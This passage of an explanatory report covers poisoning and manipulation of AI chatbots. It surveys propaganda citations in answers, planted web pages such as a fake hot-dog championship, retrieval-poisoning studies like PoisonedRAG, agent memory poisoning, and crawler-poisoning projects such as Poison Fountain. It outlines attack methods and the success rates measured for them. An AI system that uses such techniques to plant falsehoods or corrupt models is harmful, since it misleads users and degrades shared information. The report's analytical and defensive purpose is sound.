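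Answers in Latvian cited hostile sources least often, even though Latvian has fewer than two million speakers. This also gives some reason to doubt that small languages are the most exposed. A small language with its own working press may be safer in this respect than a large one in which a hostile state is a major publisher.

In an earlier study, from October 2025, ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, and the language of the question made little difference. ISD didn't ask anything in Russian, the language with the highest rate in Latvia, so its results don't necessarily contradict the Latvian ones.

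Questions with a pro-Russian slant drew more of these citations. A repost of ISD's key findings, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek*, adds that questions about peace talks produced twice as many as questions about Ukrainian refugees did. Peace talks are hardly a data void, but Russian state media can be a legitimate source on them, for example on what the Russian government is demanding. A citation count does not distinguish this use from a link to an invented atrocity.

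### Claims that reliable media haven't covered

The GDI study deliberately targeted data voids. Its questions were based on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered, and it put them to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

"Repeated" includes answers that also warned the user. When Claude repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted the claim 60% of the time and presented it as true 28% of the time. The figures for Mistral were 20% and 48%. Claude therefore presented a contested claim as true in about 20% of all 128 answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

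One question was about the claim that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says is false. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it had found no independent confirmation. Across eight answers, Mistral sometimes said there was no evidence for the claim and sometimes stated it as fact.

GDI also tested whether blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results would help. In 34 matched pairs of answers, the number affected by those sites fell from 30 to 1. But the number that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to prove that blocking doesn't help, but it shows that a lab can remove nearly all exposure to a list of bad sites without visibly improving the answers, perhaps because other sites carry the same claims.

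In a study published in July, the think tank Demos tested claims from one sanctioned source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021 as a fake human-rights organisation. Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts in English, French and German for five models (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*).

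They collected about 3,000 answers. In 16.6% of them, the model endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. In one failure, GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products.

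*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), a summary by one of the researchers, calls the five models "frontier", which is generous for a group that included GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2. OpenAI replied that the model in the study had been retired and had never been the public version of ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished its raw model from its finished product, which has additional checks.

Miller also argues that the foundation's operators set up their pages for machines to read, partly because 98% of the pages the researchers audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post, objects that a standard website plugin produces this setting by default and that Demos's own site has it too. The objection looks right. The setting can hardly be a sign of an influence operation, since it also appears on Insurance Journal's reprint of *Russia's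 Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), an investigation of Russian propaganda.

The blog post also faults the Demos researchers for not checking whether the models had retrieved the claims or learned them in training. Miller describes the problem as one of retrieval, and the 437 different links in the answers support this for the answers that contain them. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help explain the answers without links.

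### Why the percentages differ so much

The published rates run from 4% to 71%, mainly because the researchers asked different kinds of questions and counted different things.

| Study | What the questions were about | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False stories from the Pravda network | Repeated the story | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Ten narrow claims and three broad ones | Supported the claim | 5% |
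| Alyukov and colleagues | The same claims | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | Almost 20% |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | Endorsed the claim or treated it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI | Contested claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | Cited a source tied to a hostile state | 4.0% to 34.6% |

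The GDI rate applies only when a user asks about something that almost nobody but a propagandist has covered. It is a poor guide to an average conversation, though it may be a fair guide to the first hours after someone publishes an invented story. The Latvian rates are closer to what a voter would see, but they count sources rather than falsehoods. Only the Pravda citations in the study by Alyukov and colleagues and the 1% share in Latvia measure the network's own presence, and both are low.

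### Leaked plans to influence chatbots

Better evidence of intent comes from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. Baker and Bengani examined 73 leaked files for Bloomberg News, dated from May 2023 to April 2026. The files describe plans for imitation encyclopedias, news sites and think tanks that would influence both search engines and chatbots.

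Most of the files carry no SDA logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine. Bloomberg used historical domain records to confirm that the 42 websites in the leaked screenshots had existed. Almost all of the sites shared one Russian internet address, which also appears in the files.

A plan for Germany, dated 15 January, listed 200,000 web pages as already created. It set monthly targets of editing 100 articles and using them to "train" six AI platforms. The SDA can't train other companies' models, so "train" presumably means getting chatbots to pick up the articles. The plan is a more explicit statement of purpose than anything known about the Pravda network.

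A proposal for Armenia, dated 14 April, described a copy of Wikipedia with pro-Russian claims inserted into its most popular pages. The planners hoped for 5,000 visitors a day within three months. Baker and Bengani found three such imitation encyclopedias about Armenia online, with pages copied from the Russian edition of Wikipedia. Their hosting company suspended all three on 9 June, two days after Armenia's election, and didn't answer Bloomberg's questions.

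The link between these three sites and the SDA is circumstantial. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey, and one site's host had an office there. A group that works with the SDA also ran websites that credited their pictures to the same imitation encyclopedia. But the three sites were registered in January, about three months before the date on the proposal.

Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that copies of Wikipedia can last, because they lack the editors to keep them up to date. This may mean fewer people read them, but crawlers can collect their pages even if nobody does.

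The documents are much weaker evidence of success. Bloomberg compares the SDA to a consulting firm, with performance targets and case studies, and such a firm has a reason to impress its client. The targets for Germany count edited articles and AI platforms, and neither number measures whether any chatbot's answers changed. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. As far as Bloomberg's investigation shows, the SDA is separate from the Pravda network, so its plans don't establish why the network exists.

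Russia isn't the only state involved. Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, reports that an Israeli-funded think tank publishes AI-written essays so that chatbots will draw on them. Companies and individuals have also tried to influence chatbots' answers with false pages.

### How many people see the propaganda

Almost all the figures above come from questions that researchers wrote. One of the few estimates for real users comes from Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026), which reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites, including RT and Sputnik, in the last three months of 2025.

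That is about 100,000 visits a month. ChatGPT alone had around 120 million monthly users in the EU in September 2025, so only a very small share of chatbot users can have followed such a link. The count leaves out people who read the chatbot's summary without clicking, who are probably the larger group. It also includes people who were already looking for RT.

An audit of chatbots' answers can't show whether any of this changes people's opinions. In Armenia, Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan won decisively despite the false stories about him, but many things decide an election. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots. That data could at least show how often users ask the kind of question that leads to a propaganda site.

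## One false web page repeated by chatbots within a day

The Pravda network relies on volume, but in early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, got a false claim into several chatbots' answers with a single page. Lily Ray, a consultant who helps companies rank well in search results, had told him that one article anywhere on the web could be enough, but he found this hard to believe.

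### The invented hot-dog championship

Germain's page ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put it on his personal website, which he compares to a business card. He invented a championship in South Dakota and gave himself first place with 7.5 hot dogs. Some of the other names belonged to real reporters, who had given permission, and he made up the rest. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, as he recalled in a radio interview that May, On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*

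Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini app reproduced the text almost word for word, as did AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's ordinary search results. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Gizmodo notes that Claude may have been more discerning or just slower to pick up the page.

Some early answers included a warning that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added a statement to the page saying it was serious, and for a while the chatbots presented the claim as true. The warnings seem to have depended partly on how the page described itself.

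He also wrote a page about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the host of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for them during the interview, the AI Overview described two of them. This helps confirm his result because someone else ran the search.

Both subjects were easy targets. Almost nobody had ever searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain had created a data void and filled it himself. When he asked Google and OpenAI about it, they likewise said that nobody asks such questions, and added that they knew about the problem and were working on it.

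### What changed afterwards

Germain says the false answer stood for weeks, and also that Google's answer changed shortly after he contacted the company. When Gizmodo tried the question, Google's AI Overview said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first gave a list of hypothetical champions. When asked for real information, it attributed the story to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to Germain's page. In late May, On Point's host asked Google the question on air, and the answer described the idea as a deliberate hoax and cited Germain.

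These corrections don't show that the companies fixed the underlying weakness. Someone may have corrected this one answer by hand, and by then the searches could also find news reports explaining that the championship was fake.

Google changed the wording of its spam policies on 15 May, according to Gizmodo. Schwartz compares the two versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old definition of spam covered attempts to make content rank highly in search results, and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses". Under the policies, Google can lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results. But Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to Ticong (2026) in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*. If so, those rules were already in force when Germain's page got past them. Germain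 says that on the day of the change he found somebody else doing exactly what he had done.

### How to tell that this was retrieval

The chatbots found Germain's page by searching the web, and nothing suggests that any model had trained on it. Yet the security writer Bruce Schneier reported the test under the headline *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), and Gizmodo likewise blamed companies for feeding unvetted web pages into their models.

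The speed is the best evidence that the claim came from a web search rather than training data, as it was for the fake Talarico video, because a day is far too short to train and release a model. But if a chatbot repeats a false claim a year after its publication, the claim could have come from either source.

Links to the page and near-verbatim copying also point to retrieval. A model can easily copy a page in its prompt, but it is unlikely to reproduce a short article that appeared once among trillions of training tokens. The later corrections are also consistent with retrieval, since search results can change at any time.

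If a chatbot's search can be switched off, an observer can test where a claim came from more directly by asking the same question with search on and off. If the claim appears only with search on, it almost certainly came from retrieval. If it appears both times, the model may have learned it in training or taken it from the question, so the question should be worded neutrally.

The test works best on a model whose training data ends before the page went up. Results for the hot-dog claim would now be hard to interpret, because the training data runs to May 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and July 2026 for Claude Opus 5. Either model could have learned about the championship in training, most likely as a hoax.

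### Commercial uses and an alleged fraud

Germain found companies influencing AI answers in similar ways. According to Gizmodo, one brand of cannabis gummies got AI tools to falsely describe its products as "free from side effects". When asked about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts, AI tools took their answers from press releases for the firms they ranked highest. Germain also told Scientific American that AI answers about a medical product relied on a fake study a company had put online.

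Many companies publish a list of the best products in their field and put their own first. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that by May 2025 people in the industry had noticed AI Overviews citing such lists as authoritative. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT cited a company's own list in about 44% of answers to questions about the best product of some kind. Some of those companies may deserve their ranking, so the figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT repeated a falsehood. Businesses also wrote such lists for ordinary search engines long before chatbots existed, so a citation doesn't prove that the company was trying to influence an AI system.

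The FBI alleges that an Oregon man and a partner used the method for fraud. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports that they allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women, and that manipulated AI Overviews helped convince the women that the man played in the NFL. If true, this is a counterexample to the companies' claim that nobody asks such obscure questions, because a woman who has just met an unknown football player might well look him up, even if hardly anyone else would.

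### How often planted text changes an answer

These cases show that planted pages can work, but not how often. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured the success rate for systems that search a fixed database rather than the live web. For each question, the researchers chose a false answer and added five texts supporting it to a database of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The system gave the planted answer to 97% of the questions. The peer-reviewed version was presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

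The planted share of the database was

$$\frac{5}{2{,}681{,}468 + 5} \approx 0.00019\%.$$

This is close to the poison rate from 250 documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, but the resemblance is a coincidence. A retrieval system passes only the few best-matching texts in its database to the model. If it passes on five, all five can be planted. Zou and colleagues also wrote their texts for particular questions, assumed that an attacker could add them to the database, and tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

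In web search, a planted page usually competes with honest ones. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of the ten search results with invented pages promoting a product or service, and counted an attack as successful if the model recommended it.

| Planted results | Average success across 13 models | Highest for any model |
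|---|---|---|
| One of ten, in four versions | 0.3% to 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three of ten, apparently independent | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three of ten, citing one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Overall attack success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Rates also differed between models from the same company, with Claude Haiku 4.5, also from Anthropic, at 12.5%. Instructing models to examine their sources critically lowered success rates but did not bring them to zero.

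Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score does not guarantee that other Claude models would do as well. The later Claude Sonnet 5 did worse in GDI's study of data voids. The difference is probably due in large part to Chen and colleagues always leaving at least seven genuine results in place. A suspicious model can also reject legitimate software. In a side test on software for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real program, in 8 of 10 cases even though no content had been planted.

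Chen and colleagues assumed that the planted pages would appear in the search results, so their rates don't account for the chance that the pages won't appear. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, included the search step in their study of deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, sites where anyone can post or edit, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved. The same few pages often came up for different questions on a topic.

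The researchers altered one such page in a simulation, without changing the real site. The agents retrieved the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs. According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of the reports cited it. In the introduction, however, the same range is the share of reports that mentioned the promoted product or place when the search had returned the altered text. If the introduction is correct, roughly 22% to 39% of all reports would have mentioned the product or place. Either way, a single page could affect answers to many differently worded questions.

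The researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial agents without planting text on the live web. But after an early version of their paper became public, several online communities, including a Reddit forum about medical supplements, reported that people were already posting there to manipulate AI answers, and changed their moderation. The researchers then simulated an attack using 460 questions about risky supplements, and one altered page led the agents to recommend an invented compound 10% of the time. Excluding all pages of this kind stopped the attack but made the agents' reports worse.

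### When a retrieved falsehood outlasts its page

A false claim can stay in search-based answers after the original page is gone if other pages repeat it, even to debunk it. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an old Reddit joke that wasn't meant to mislead AI systems. According to a Verge report relayed by Fortune (2024), Google later gave the same advice, citing a Business Insider article about the mistake.

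The same thing may have helped Germain. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a page claiming she had won a later contest, but a chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his BBC article and various blog posts strengthened his claim, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. Later coverage seems to have had the opposite effect, since Google eventually described the championship as a hoax. Whether a debunking corrects or reinforces a false claim depends on whether the system uses the whole article or only the false sentence it quotes.

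Copies can also deceive experienced reporters. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes how unreliable answers in Google's search and the fictional website of a real company reinforced each other, which made Elliott think he had missed something major in his own reporting. The phone numbers listed online for a supposed multinational oil-storage company also belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office.

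An AI agent with long-term memory could keep a false claim even if every copy disappeared from the web. On 4 August 2026 the security company Forcepoint published a demonstration in which a simulated travel assistant read a web page, stored the name of an invented emergency provider and recommended it a month later when a flight was cancelled. Quasa's *AI Agents Can Retain Poisoned Web Claims for Months* (2026) explains that the month was simulated and that Forcepoint did not attack any commercial assistant. The attack works only if an agent saves claims from untrusted pages and later relies on them. An assistant that stores only what its user has confirmed would be much harder to mislead. Storing the source with each memory would also let the agent check where a claim came from before acting on it.

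Retrieved falsehoods could also end up in training data. A crawler might copy the original page while it is online, or a later page that repeats a chatbot's false answer. DFRLab's audit of the Pravda network suggests that planted pages can get at least part of the way into training data. But it is still an inference that a later model could learn a planted claim from a chatbot's published answer. A researcher could test this by switching off search and asking future models about Germain's hula-hooping officers. That claim might make a better test than his hot-dog championship because fewer articles have debunked it.

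## Website owners who feed false data to AI crawlers

Some website owners announce that they are giving AI crawlers false data and explain why, unlike state propagandists and marketers, who usually hide what they are doing. Some want to weaken AI systems in general, while others only want crawlers to stop copying their work or overloading their servers.

### Poison Fountain

The organisers of Poison Fountain, which launched in early January 2026, openly want to damage AI models. They provide a practically endless stream of corrupted text and ask website owners to pass it to crawlers through hidden links. In *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, Landymore (2026) reports that the text is computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

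An unnamed insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the organisers work for major American AI companies. If so, they are sabotaging their own industry's products, but the claim rests on this one source.

Poison Fountain's organisers write on its website that machine intelligence threatens the human species, a view they share with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who now warns against the technology. In response, they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The insider argued that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread around the world, so only weapons are left, and described Poison Fountain as one of them.

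The project also appeals to research showing that a small amount of poisoned data can do a lot of harm. In *Poison Fountain*, a thread that atomic128 started on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter traced this idea to the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues and asked how it could apply to the project. Every poisoned document in that study contained the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's text varies each time and has no obvious trigger.

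The project's reasoning has a serious gap. Souly and colleagues planted one narrow association, which doesn't show that a few hundred pages of assorted buggy code would make a model worse at programming. General damage seems to depend on the share of training data that is poisoned, as Halder and colleagues found, and public code already contained many bugs long before anyone added more on purpose.

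The project's supporters may have drawn the same conclusion, because they are now aiming for volume. By April they had a Reddit community, r/PoisonFountain, whose goal was to supply crawlers with one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026, according to AI Minor News' *"Feed the AI Some Poison!"* (2026). At about four bytes per token, that is

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{4\ \text{bytes per token}} = 250 \text{ billion tokens}$$

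a day, enough to fill a 10-trillion-token corpus in 40 days if labs kept all of it. They won't, since the goal counts what websites send to crawlers, before any filter or deduplication step.

AI Minor News describes the movement as retaliation by site owners against aggressive data collection, whereas the organisers are motivated by fear for the human species. Site owners who only want less aggressive crawling might stop feeding crawlers false data once they got it, but the organisers would have no reason to stop.

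### Image tools, decoy pages and fonts

Artists were altering their own work to resist AI well before Poison Fountain. In 2023, researchers at the University of Chicago developed two tools for this, Glaze and Nightshade, which change a picture in ways people barely notice. Glaze is meant to stop image generators from imitating an artist's style. Nightshade is closer to data poisoning, because it is meant to disrupt the training of models that use the picture.

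A later study, summarised in Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026), found that people can get around image protections such as Glaze fairly easily, sometimes just by resizing the image, and that these protections give artists a false sense of security. The artist has to choose one form of protection before publishing, while someone who wants to copy the style can try many ways of removing it. Wilkowski also doubts that Glaze would work against today's models, because its developers designed it with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in mind.

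Police have also taken up the idea. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* announces Silverer, a tool that subtly alters pictures to make it harder for criminals to turn them into deepfakes or child abuse material. As with Glaze, people apply it to their own pictures to prevent a particular misuse.

Decoy pages have a different purpose: to waste a crawler's time. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, offers a system called AI Labyrinth that shows suspected AI scrapers hidden links to a maze of machine-written pages. PC Gamer quotes Cloudflare's explanation that no human would follow four such links in a row, so any visitor who does is very likely a bot. Cloudflare can then add that bot to its list of known offenders, so the maze would be useful even if no model trained on it.

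Independent programmers have built similar traps, called tarpits. The maker of one, Nepenthes, warns that it is deliberately malicious software and puts a heavy load on its user's processor, according to another PC Gamer report. Trapped crawlers also keep using electricity, and their operators might respond by adding more crawlers.

A second tarpit, Iocaine, traps crawlers and feeds them data meant to poison AI models. Its developer, Nagy, said in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* that he mainly wanted to help rights holders wall off their content and stop crawlers from "crawling with abandon", but that he also welcomes as many poisoning attacks as possible. He said serving Iocaine's pages costs about the same as serving his real website.

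In 2026, designers began to offer fonts for the same purpose. In July, a Brazilian studio and a Danish type foundry released ShieldFont. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) reports that it gives scrapers gibberish in place of the site's content. In December, Gach's *New ‘Machine Resistant’ Font Can’t Be Read By AI* (2026) covered a font with a similar aim. If people can still read the page, a crawler could in principle take a picture of it and read the text from that, which is easy for a few pages but would be expensive for billions.

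### What it means to ignore robots.txt

Many people who set these traps say that crawlers ignored their robots.txt files. A rule in that file is an explicit request from the site's owner, but the server sends the page whether or not the crawler follows it. A crawler that ignores the rule therefore hasn't bypassed any barrier, though it may still have broken the law.

An owner needs to know a crawler's name to write a rule for it, but Wenger, a computer scientist at Duke University, points out that the existing ways of identifying AI crawlers rely partly on companies' voluntary disclosure (2026). A page can also reach a lab even when every crawler obeys the site's rules. For example, a site that blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but not Common Crawl's crawler may end up in OpenAI's training data, because OpenAI also uses Common Crawl.

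Crawler names in a server's log can be false. Rijo (2026), in *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses*, reports that programs searching for files with passwords and keys falsely used the names of ClaudeBot and 12 other AI crawlers. An owner who found "ClaudeBot" in the log might wrongly blame Anthropic for these searches.

Some owners avoid this problem by responding to a crawler's behavior rather than its name. *Poisoning Well*, an essay by a site owner, has a normal version for people and search engines and a nonsense version behind a link that crawlers are asked not to follow. In principle, only crawlers that ignore this request get the nonsense, whoever operates them.

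### A Reddit joke in DuckDuckGo's answers

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users a claim that President Trump had died of rabies. The claim came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group separate from r/PoisonFountain, whose members post absurd falsehoods hoping that AI systems will repeat them. The group started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

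The answer came through retrieval. Search Assist, the feature that produced it, looks for relevant web pages and generates a short answer from them, according to DuckDuckGo's help pages. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, Dellinger (2026) partly excuses the company because its AI tools run on models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, but DuckDuckGo chose to put AI answers in its search results.

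Accounts differ on how the joke got into DuckDuckGo's answer. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* names Reddit as the source. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. Tom's Guide calls WKNA49 an official news channel, which seems doubtful given what it published. If the database is right, somebody had rewritten an obvious joke as news before DuckDuckGo picked it up, so the article lacked the warning signs found on the Reddit page.

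DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". It fixed the answer and planned further updates. Reddit took no action against the group. A spokesperson told AdNews that r/poisonai is "clearly satire", so Reddit's policy on misleading content would not generally apply. That fairly describes what a person sees on Reddit, but the group's stated purpose is to fool machines that process satire as fact.

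A user of the Polish site Wykop summarised a video by Gamers Nexus, which reviews computer hardware, under the title *Czas zatruć AI. Gamers Nexus zastawia pułapki na boty kradnące ich dane* ("Time to poison AI. Gamers Nexus sets traps for bots stealing its data"). According to the summary, the reviewers hid false data in their performance charts to stop AI companies from taking their work for free, and bots then gave cookie recipes instead of frame rates. The bots had probably just read the page, so this too looks like retrieval. The sabotage is fairly harmless because nobody would mistake a recipe for a frame rate, but a believable false benchmark could lead someone to buy the wrong graphics card.

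### Whether the poison reaches a trained model

Neither case shows that hostile site owners can damage a model through training, as Poison Fountain's organisers want to do. Landymore wrote in January that it was not yet clear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter out the data.

Crawlers do fetch the false pages that site owners set out for them. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run online forums, one site owner reported that an Iocaine maze had drawn about 6 million requests in two weeks, or roughly five a second. A handful of persistent crawlers could account for most of those requests, because every page in the maze leads to more pages. The maze evidently kept bots busy, but we don't know what they did with the text.

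*Anti-AI in the Wild* provides better evidence, though only from one trap. Almost none of that trap's nonsense reached the FineWeb dataset, even though FineWeb's filters weren't necessarily designed to catch this kind of text.

Bugs in plausible code are harder to spot than nonsense. Several commenters in the Hacker News thread expected labs to catch Poison Fountain's output with ordinary spam filters or a small model. Another posted a sample and asked whether anyone could find the errors at a glance without a reliable source to check against. The commenters who trusted the filters didn't report testing them on the sample.

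Labs have an advantage with code because they can run it. Post-training for programming often rewards a model for code that passes tests, which discourages buggy code. It might therefore undo much of what a model learned from Poison Fountain's text, though the experiments on whether poisoning survives post-training didn't use assorted buggy code.

Publishing the poisoned text also helps labs defend against it, because they can download samples, train a filter on them and block the sites that distribute it. One commenter suggested that the organisers were doing free work for the labs. Others replied that the text changes constantly. That would defeat a search for fixed phrases, but not necessarily a filter that had learned the general style.

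AI companies' public statements about cases like DuckDuckGo's and Germain's mostly concern search, so outsiders can't tell from them how much of Poison Fountain's text gets past a lab's training filters. Labs may not need to remove all of it. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI companies tolerate some poison on Reddit because their models still learn grammar, vocabulary and jargon from the site.

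Simple traps such as AI Labyrinth may achieve more than attempts at sabotage such as Poison Fountain. AI Labyrinth can succeed by identifying a bot, but Poison Fountain's text must get through a lab's filters and still affect the model after post-training.

### Self-defence and civil disobedience

Site owners who poison crawlers mostly argue that they are defending themselves. In *Poisoning Well*, one site owner objects that language models are trained on material their makers have no right to take, and that authors can hardly block crawlers without also blocking readers. The essay calls developers who recommend robots.txt well-meaning but naive. Thomson, an Australian researcher in visual communication, describes data poisoning as an innovative response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users.

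Crawlers also cost site owners money. Girdwood (2026) reports in *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots* that the tabletop-gaming site slowed severely in September while the bots scraped its archives. The EFF, an American digital-rights group that generally defends scraping, acknowledges that careless scrapers raise hosting costs and cause outages, and that some sites may eventually shut down. According to Parker (2026), in *Google AI Is Killing The Human Internet, According To A New Report*, Cloudflare puts non-human traffic at more than half of all internet traffic, although that includes search engines and other useful bots.

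Self-defence normally has to be necessary, proportionate and directed at whoever is causing the harm. A decoy that only a rule-breaking crawler will find meets these conditions fairly well. It is less convincing as a defence against server load, because a server that receives 6 million requests for maze pages still has to answer them. A maze reduces the load only if its pages take fewer resources to serve than the real ones or if it helps the owner block the bots. The last condition is the hardest for Poison Fountain to meet, because its organisers want to harm AI systems in general, including those of developers who never crawled the participating sites.

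In an essay republished by Stuff (2026), three academics at Monash University argue that data poisoning may be justified as civil disobedience, even where it is illegal. Their argument covers more than protecting one's own site. They say that AI companies operate with the state's approval in ways that affect people's rights to privacy, copyright and secure work, among others, and that breaking the law can be justified when legal practices cause serious injustice. They quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience one of the "stabilising devices" of a constitutional system.

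Rawls defined civil disobedience more narrowly, as a public, non-violent act that appeals to the community's sense of justice, usually to change a law or policy. A site owner who announces a trap and demands payment or consent comes reasonably close to this definition. Poison Fountain fits less well because its insider remains anonymous and has given up on stopping AI by political means.

The essay's other comparison is with sabotage in labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls. That seems closer to what Poison Fountain does, and it also shows the difficulty with such sabotage, which affected the guests even though the workers' dispute was with the hotel.

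### Objections and replies

The Monash academics themselves warn that people trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model could mislead users who never agreed to take part in a protest. Buggy code could also end up in software that other people depend on. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* likewise argues that poisoning worsens the failings that critics of AI complain about.

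Some supporters accept this downside. When a Hacker News commenter objected that poisoning only makes models unstable and unsafe, another answered "Good" and said that the sooner people lost trust in language models, the better. A third, responding to a worry about fatal medical advice, suggested that relying on a chatbot for medical advice is already unsafe. One commenter also argued that every delay in AI development gives people more time to take more serious action.

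The reply about trust is flawed because the mistakes that make people lose trust in a model are the ones they notice, which a lab can also find and fix. The errors most likely to remain are the ones nobody notices, and these harm users without making them more careful. The argument about buying time doesn't depend on anyone noticing errors, but it does depend on poisoning slowing AI development, and there is little sign of that so far.

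Poisoning could also strengthen the companies it is aimed at. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that large labs have well-funded teams working on data quality, and one asked whether poisoning would cement the oligopoly. Universities and open projects depend more on Common Crawl and published filters. Those filters vary widely in strictness, so a small developer who chose a lax one could take in far more junk. *Anti-AI in the Wild* compared only public pipelines, so it doesn't show how much better the large labs' private filters are.

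A university crawler that follows robots.txt won't enter a tarpit the file places off limits, which is a good defense of tarpits when researchers do their own crawling. But researchers who use data someone else collected can still end up with false text, because they inherit whatever that crawler picked up.

Other people besides AI companies need an accurate web. Tori Noble writes in Techdirt that journalists, researchers and watchdog groups use crawling to report news, find security flaws and investigate discrimination, and that the Internet Archive uses it to preserve old versions of websites. If an archive's crawler saves a false benchmark chart, the archive may still have it long after the reviewer has taken it down. Fonts that display gibberish as readable text could cause a more immediate problem. A screen reader, which reads a page aloud to a blind person, generally works from the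 underlying text, so it might read out the gibberish.

Site owners can answer that the online record is already deteriorating because machine-written pages are multiplying and crawlers may drive some sites offline. The EFF holds AI companies partly responsible and urges them not to "poison the well of the open web". An owner can also limit the damage by keeping the real pages accurate and sending only suspected scrapers to other pages, as Cloudflare does. This protects archives and researchers as long as the owner can tell them apart from scrapers, which is hard because any bot can give a false name.

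## Detecting planted content and recording where data came from

A crawler can't detect which website owners have given it false pages, so a lab has to look for planted text in the data it has collected. Removing a page before training is easy. After training, the lab can only search the model for signs of poisoning and try to train the poisoning out. Records of where each document came from can help at both stages, although they show a document's origin and whether it has changed, not whether it is true.

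### What filters catch before training

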